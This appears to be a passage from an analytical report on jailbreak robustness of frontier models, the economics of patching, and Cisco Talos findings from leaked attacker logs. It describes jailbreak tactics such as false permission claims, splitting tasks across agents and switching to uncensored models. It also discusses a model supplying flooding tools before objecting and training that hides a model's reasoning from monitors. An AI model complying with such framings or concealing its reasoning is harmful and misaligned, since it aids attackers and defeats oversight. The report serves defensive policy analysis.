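These errors matter most in biology, where the scoring missed a third of the real successes and random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 requests would score 67%, below the 75% threshold. The misses may have been concentrated among vaguer answers, which would make this less of a problem. The same procedure had also found ten universal biology jailbreaks in an earlier model, Grok 4.3, so it could detect them.

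### Why some kinds of harm are better defended

The expert's combinations produced those ten biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. The developer apparently improved the model's defenses in biology without making it more robust in general. FAR.AI's announcement describes a $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as effective in every domain, without accounting for the biology result.

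*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes the same unevenness in a model that took the UK AI Security Institute about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. A patch or published test for one domain is therefore little evidence of robustness in others. Uneven protection also allows displacement within a single model, since someone who cannot get help with a biological weapon may ask about explosives instead. If the second choice would do less damage, the defense has still reduced the harm.

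The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. Using a publicly known attack, an expert found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first model in ten minutes. Finding one in the second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The second model was harder to jailbreak, but the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

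The institute found little sign that models become more robust simply by becoming more capable and better at recognizing what a user is trying to do. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into building and testing their defenses, though none of these studies measured that effort directly. The gap between domains supports this explanation, since a model's general capability cannot explain why it resists attacks for five hours on one subject and ten minutes on another. But effort may not explain the whole gap, because the institute also points out that subjects with fewer legitimate uses are easier to defend, as the developer can block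 more without inconveniencing honest users.

FAR.AI's results fit the same explanation. The two models that withstood the attacks in July 2026 came from Anthropic, which had used classifiers around its most capable models since May 2025, and OpenAI, which had used several layers of defenses since July 2025. Timm and colleagues argue that other developers could reach a similar standard with already public methods, such as monitoring a model's reasoning and internal activations as well as its inputs and outputs.

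### When a higher price protects anyone

Because attackers can take the cheapest remaining route, what a patch achieves depends on the price of the same help elsewhere.

As an invented example, suppose jailbreaking model A costs $500 and a patch raises this to $10,000. Among 100 would-be attackers, 50 can spend at least $300, 30 at least $500, 12 at least $2,000 and 5 at least $10,000. The table shows how many attackers can afford the help before and after the patch.

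| Cheapest other model that gives the same help | Before the patch to A | After the patch to A |
|---|---|---|
| One that costs $300 | 50 | 50 |
| One that costs $2,000 | 30 | 12 |
| None | 30 | 5 |

The patch makes model A twenty times as expensive to break in both the first and last rows, but it stops no attackers in the first row and 25 of the 30 who could otherwise have afforded an attack in the last.

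The value of a patch can also change after its release. Suppose the developer of the $300 model in the first row later raises its price to $10,000 as well. The number of attackers who can afford the help then falls from 50 to 5. If model A had still cost $500, the number would have fallen only to 30. Each developer's patches are worth more when other developers patch their models too, which is the argument for a common minimum standard like the one FAR.AI proposes.

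The example holds only if the other model gives the *same* help. Anthropic's tests suggest that this was true of the bypass it patched in Fable 5, since weaker models could find the same software flaws. When a new model can do something dangerous that no other model can, the last row applies, and a patch can help a lot.

That position is temporary. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute put the gap between the best closed models and the best open ones at four to eight months. During that time, strong defenses on a leading model can keep a dangerous ability out of most attackers' reach while governments and companies prepare for its spread. Once an open model has caught up, anyone can download it and cheaply remove its refusals, and no developer can patch the copies. By July 2026, open models were approaching the hacking skills of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according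 to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026).

The example also assumes that attackers know how hard each model is to jailbreak and don't mind switching. Some will give up after the first refusal, and others may be noticed while they try one service after another. A patch to a popular model can stop these people even if another model is easier to jailbreak.

### What attackers' own records contain

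Logs from real attackers offer a check on this reasoning. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the security research group of the technology company Cisco, published an analysis of logs from attackers' use of AI. The attackers had accidentally exposed the logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). The logs included prompt histories from Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini.

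One of these attackers switched models, as we would expect from the price example. This Spanish speaker had built an AI agent to find weaknesses in small applications that run inside the messaging service Telegram. The first model objected, and the attacker spent a lot of time trying to persuade it before switching to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. The agent then copied at least one application's database, which contained more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallet records. The first model's refusals delayed the attacker but did not protect those users.

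Most of the others had no reason to switch models. Cisco Talos found that attackers usually just claimed to own the systems they were targeting, or described the work as a security competition or a paid search for flaws, and the model complied. It found no sophisticated encodings or similar tricks. Some attackers also divided a project into parts that looked harmless. The group behind a toolkit called Hephaestus spread its attacks across more than a dozen specialized agents, none of which had the whole plan, and met little or no resistance.

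A patch against encodings or optimized strings would have made no difference to these people. A patch against false claims of permission would be more relevant, but security researchers make the same claims truthfully, and the model cannot tell true claims from false ones by the text alone. Checking a customer's identity or asking for proof of permission would be a more direct way to tell them apart.

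Refusals can also come too late. One attacker asked a model for software to flood websites with traffic, claiming it was for testing a home network. The model began to object when the conversation made the real purpose clear, but by then it had supplied working tools. The attacker seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions that could carry out such attacks. The model's later objections made it harder for the attacker to fix and improve the tools, which matters for someone with little programming skill.

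In other cases, models pressed apparent novices for proof that they had permission to test a company's systems. The logs contain no overall refusal rate, and they overrepresent attackers who carelessly exposed their files. Anyone who gave up after the first refusal would have left little evidence. The logs therefore show that some attackers move to other models, but not how common this is.

Axios also reports that some of the attackers appeared to be using companies' compromised AI accounts and access tokens. This weakens bans in particular, because the ban falls on the account's real owner and the attacker moves on to another account. Underground markets also sell jailbroken models, according to Axios' July report, so buyers don't need to know how to jailbreak one.

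Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described a similar supply of models in November 2026. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen AI-assisted attacks increase since September. The agency attributed the attacks' lower cost largely to widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness.

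A provider can still patch the model behind a resold account and look for accounts whose use suddenly changes or comes from many places at once, but it can do nothing about an open model running on the attacker's own computer. The agency did not say how many attackers used resold accounts and how many used open models, or whether they had tried a better-defended model first. Some may have chosen open models because they were cheap, so the rise in attacks is not in itself evidence that patches drove attackers to other models.

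Access to fine-tuning can also create weaknesses in a hosted model that are hard to fix, according to the UK AI Security Institute.

Stricter safeguards can slow the people responding to an attack. Cisco Talos describes how a cloud model refused to analyze forensic data during a breach at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, which delayed the company's response. An attacker who meets such a refusal can switch to an uncensored model, and defenders may be able to do the same, but only if their organization has one ready and lets staff give it sensitive data.

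### Displacement within a model

Training could also move an unwanted behavior to where developers are less likely to see it, even without an attacker. Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring a model's written reasoning because the reasoning may reveal harmful compliance that an encoded answer hides. A patch that trained the model to stop writing the thoughts the monitor looks for would reduce the number of alarms even if the model gave just as much harmful help.
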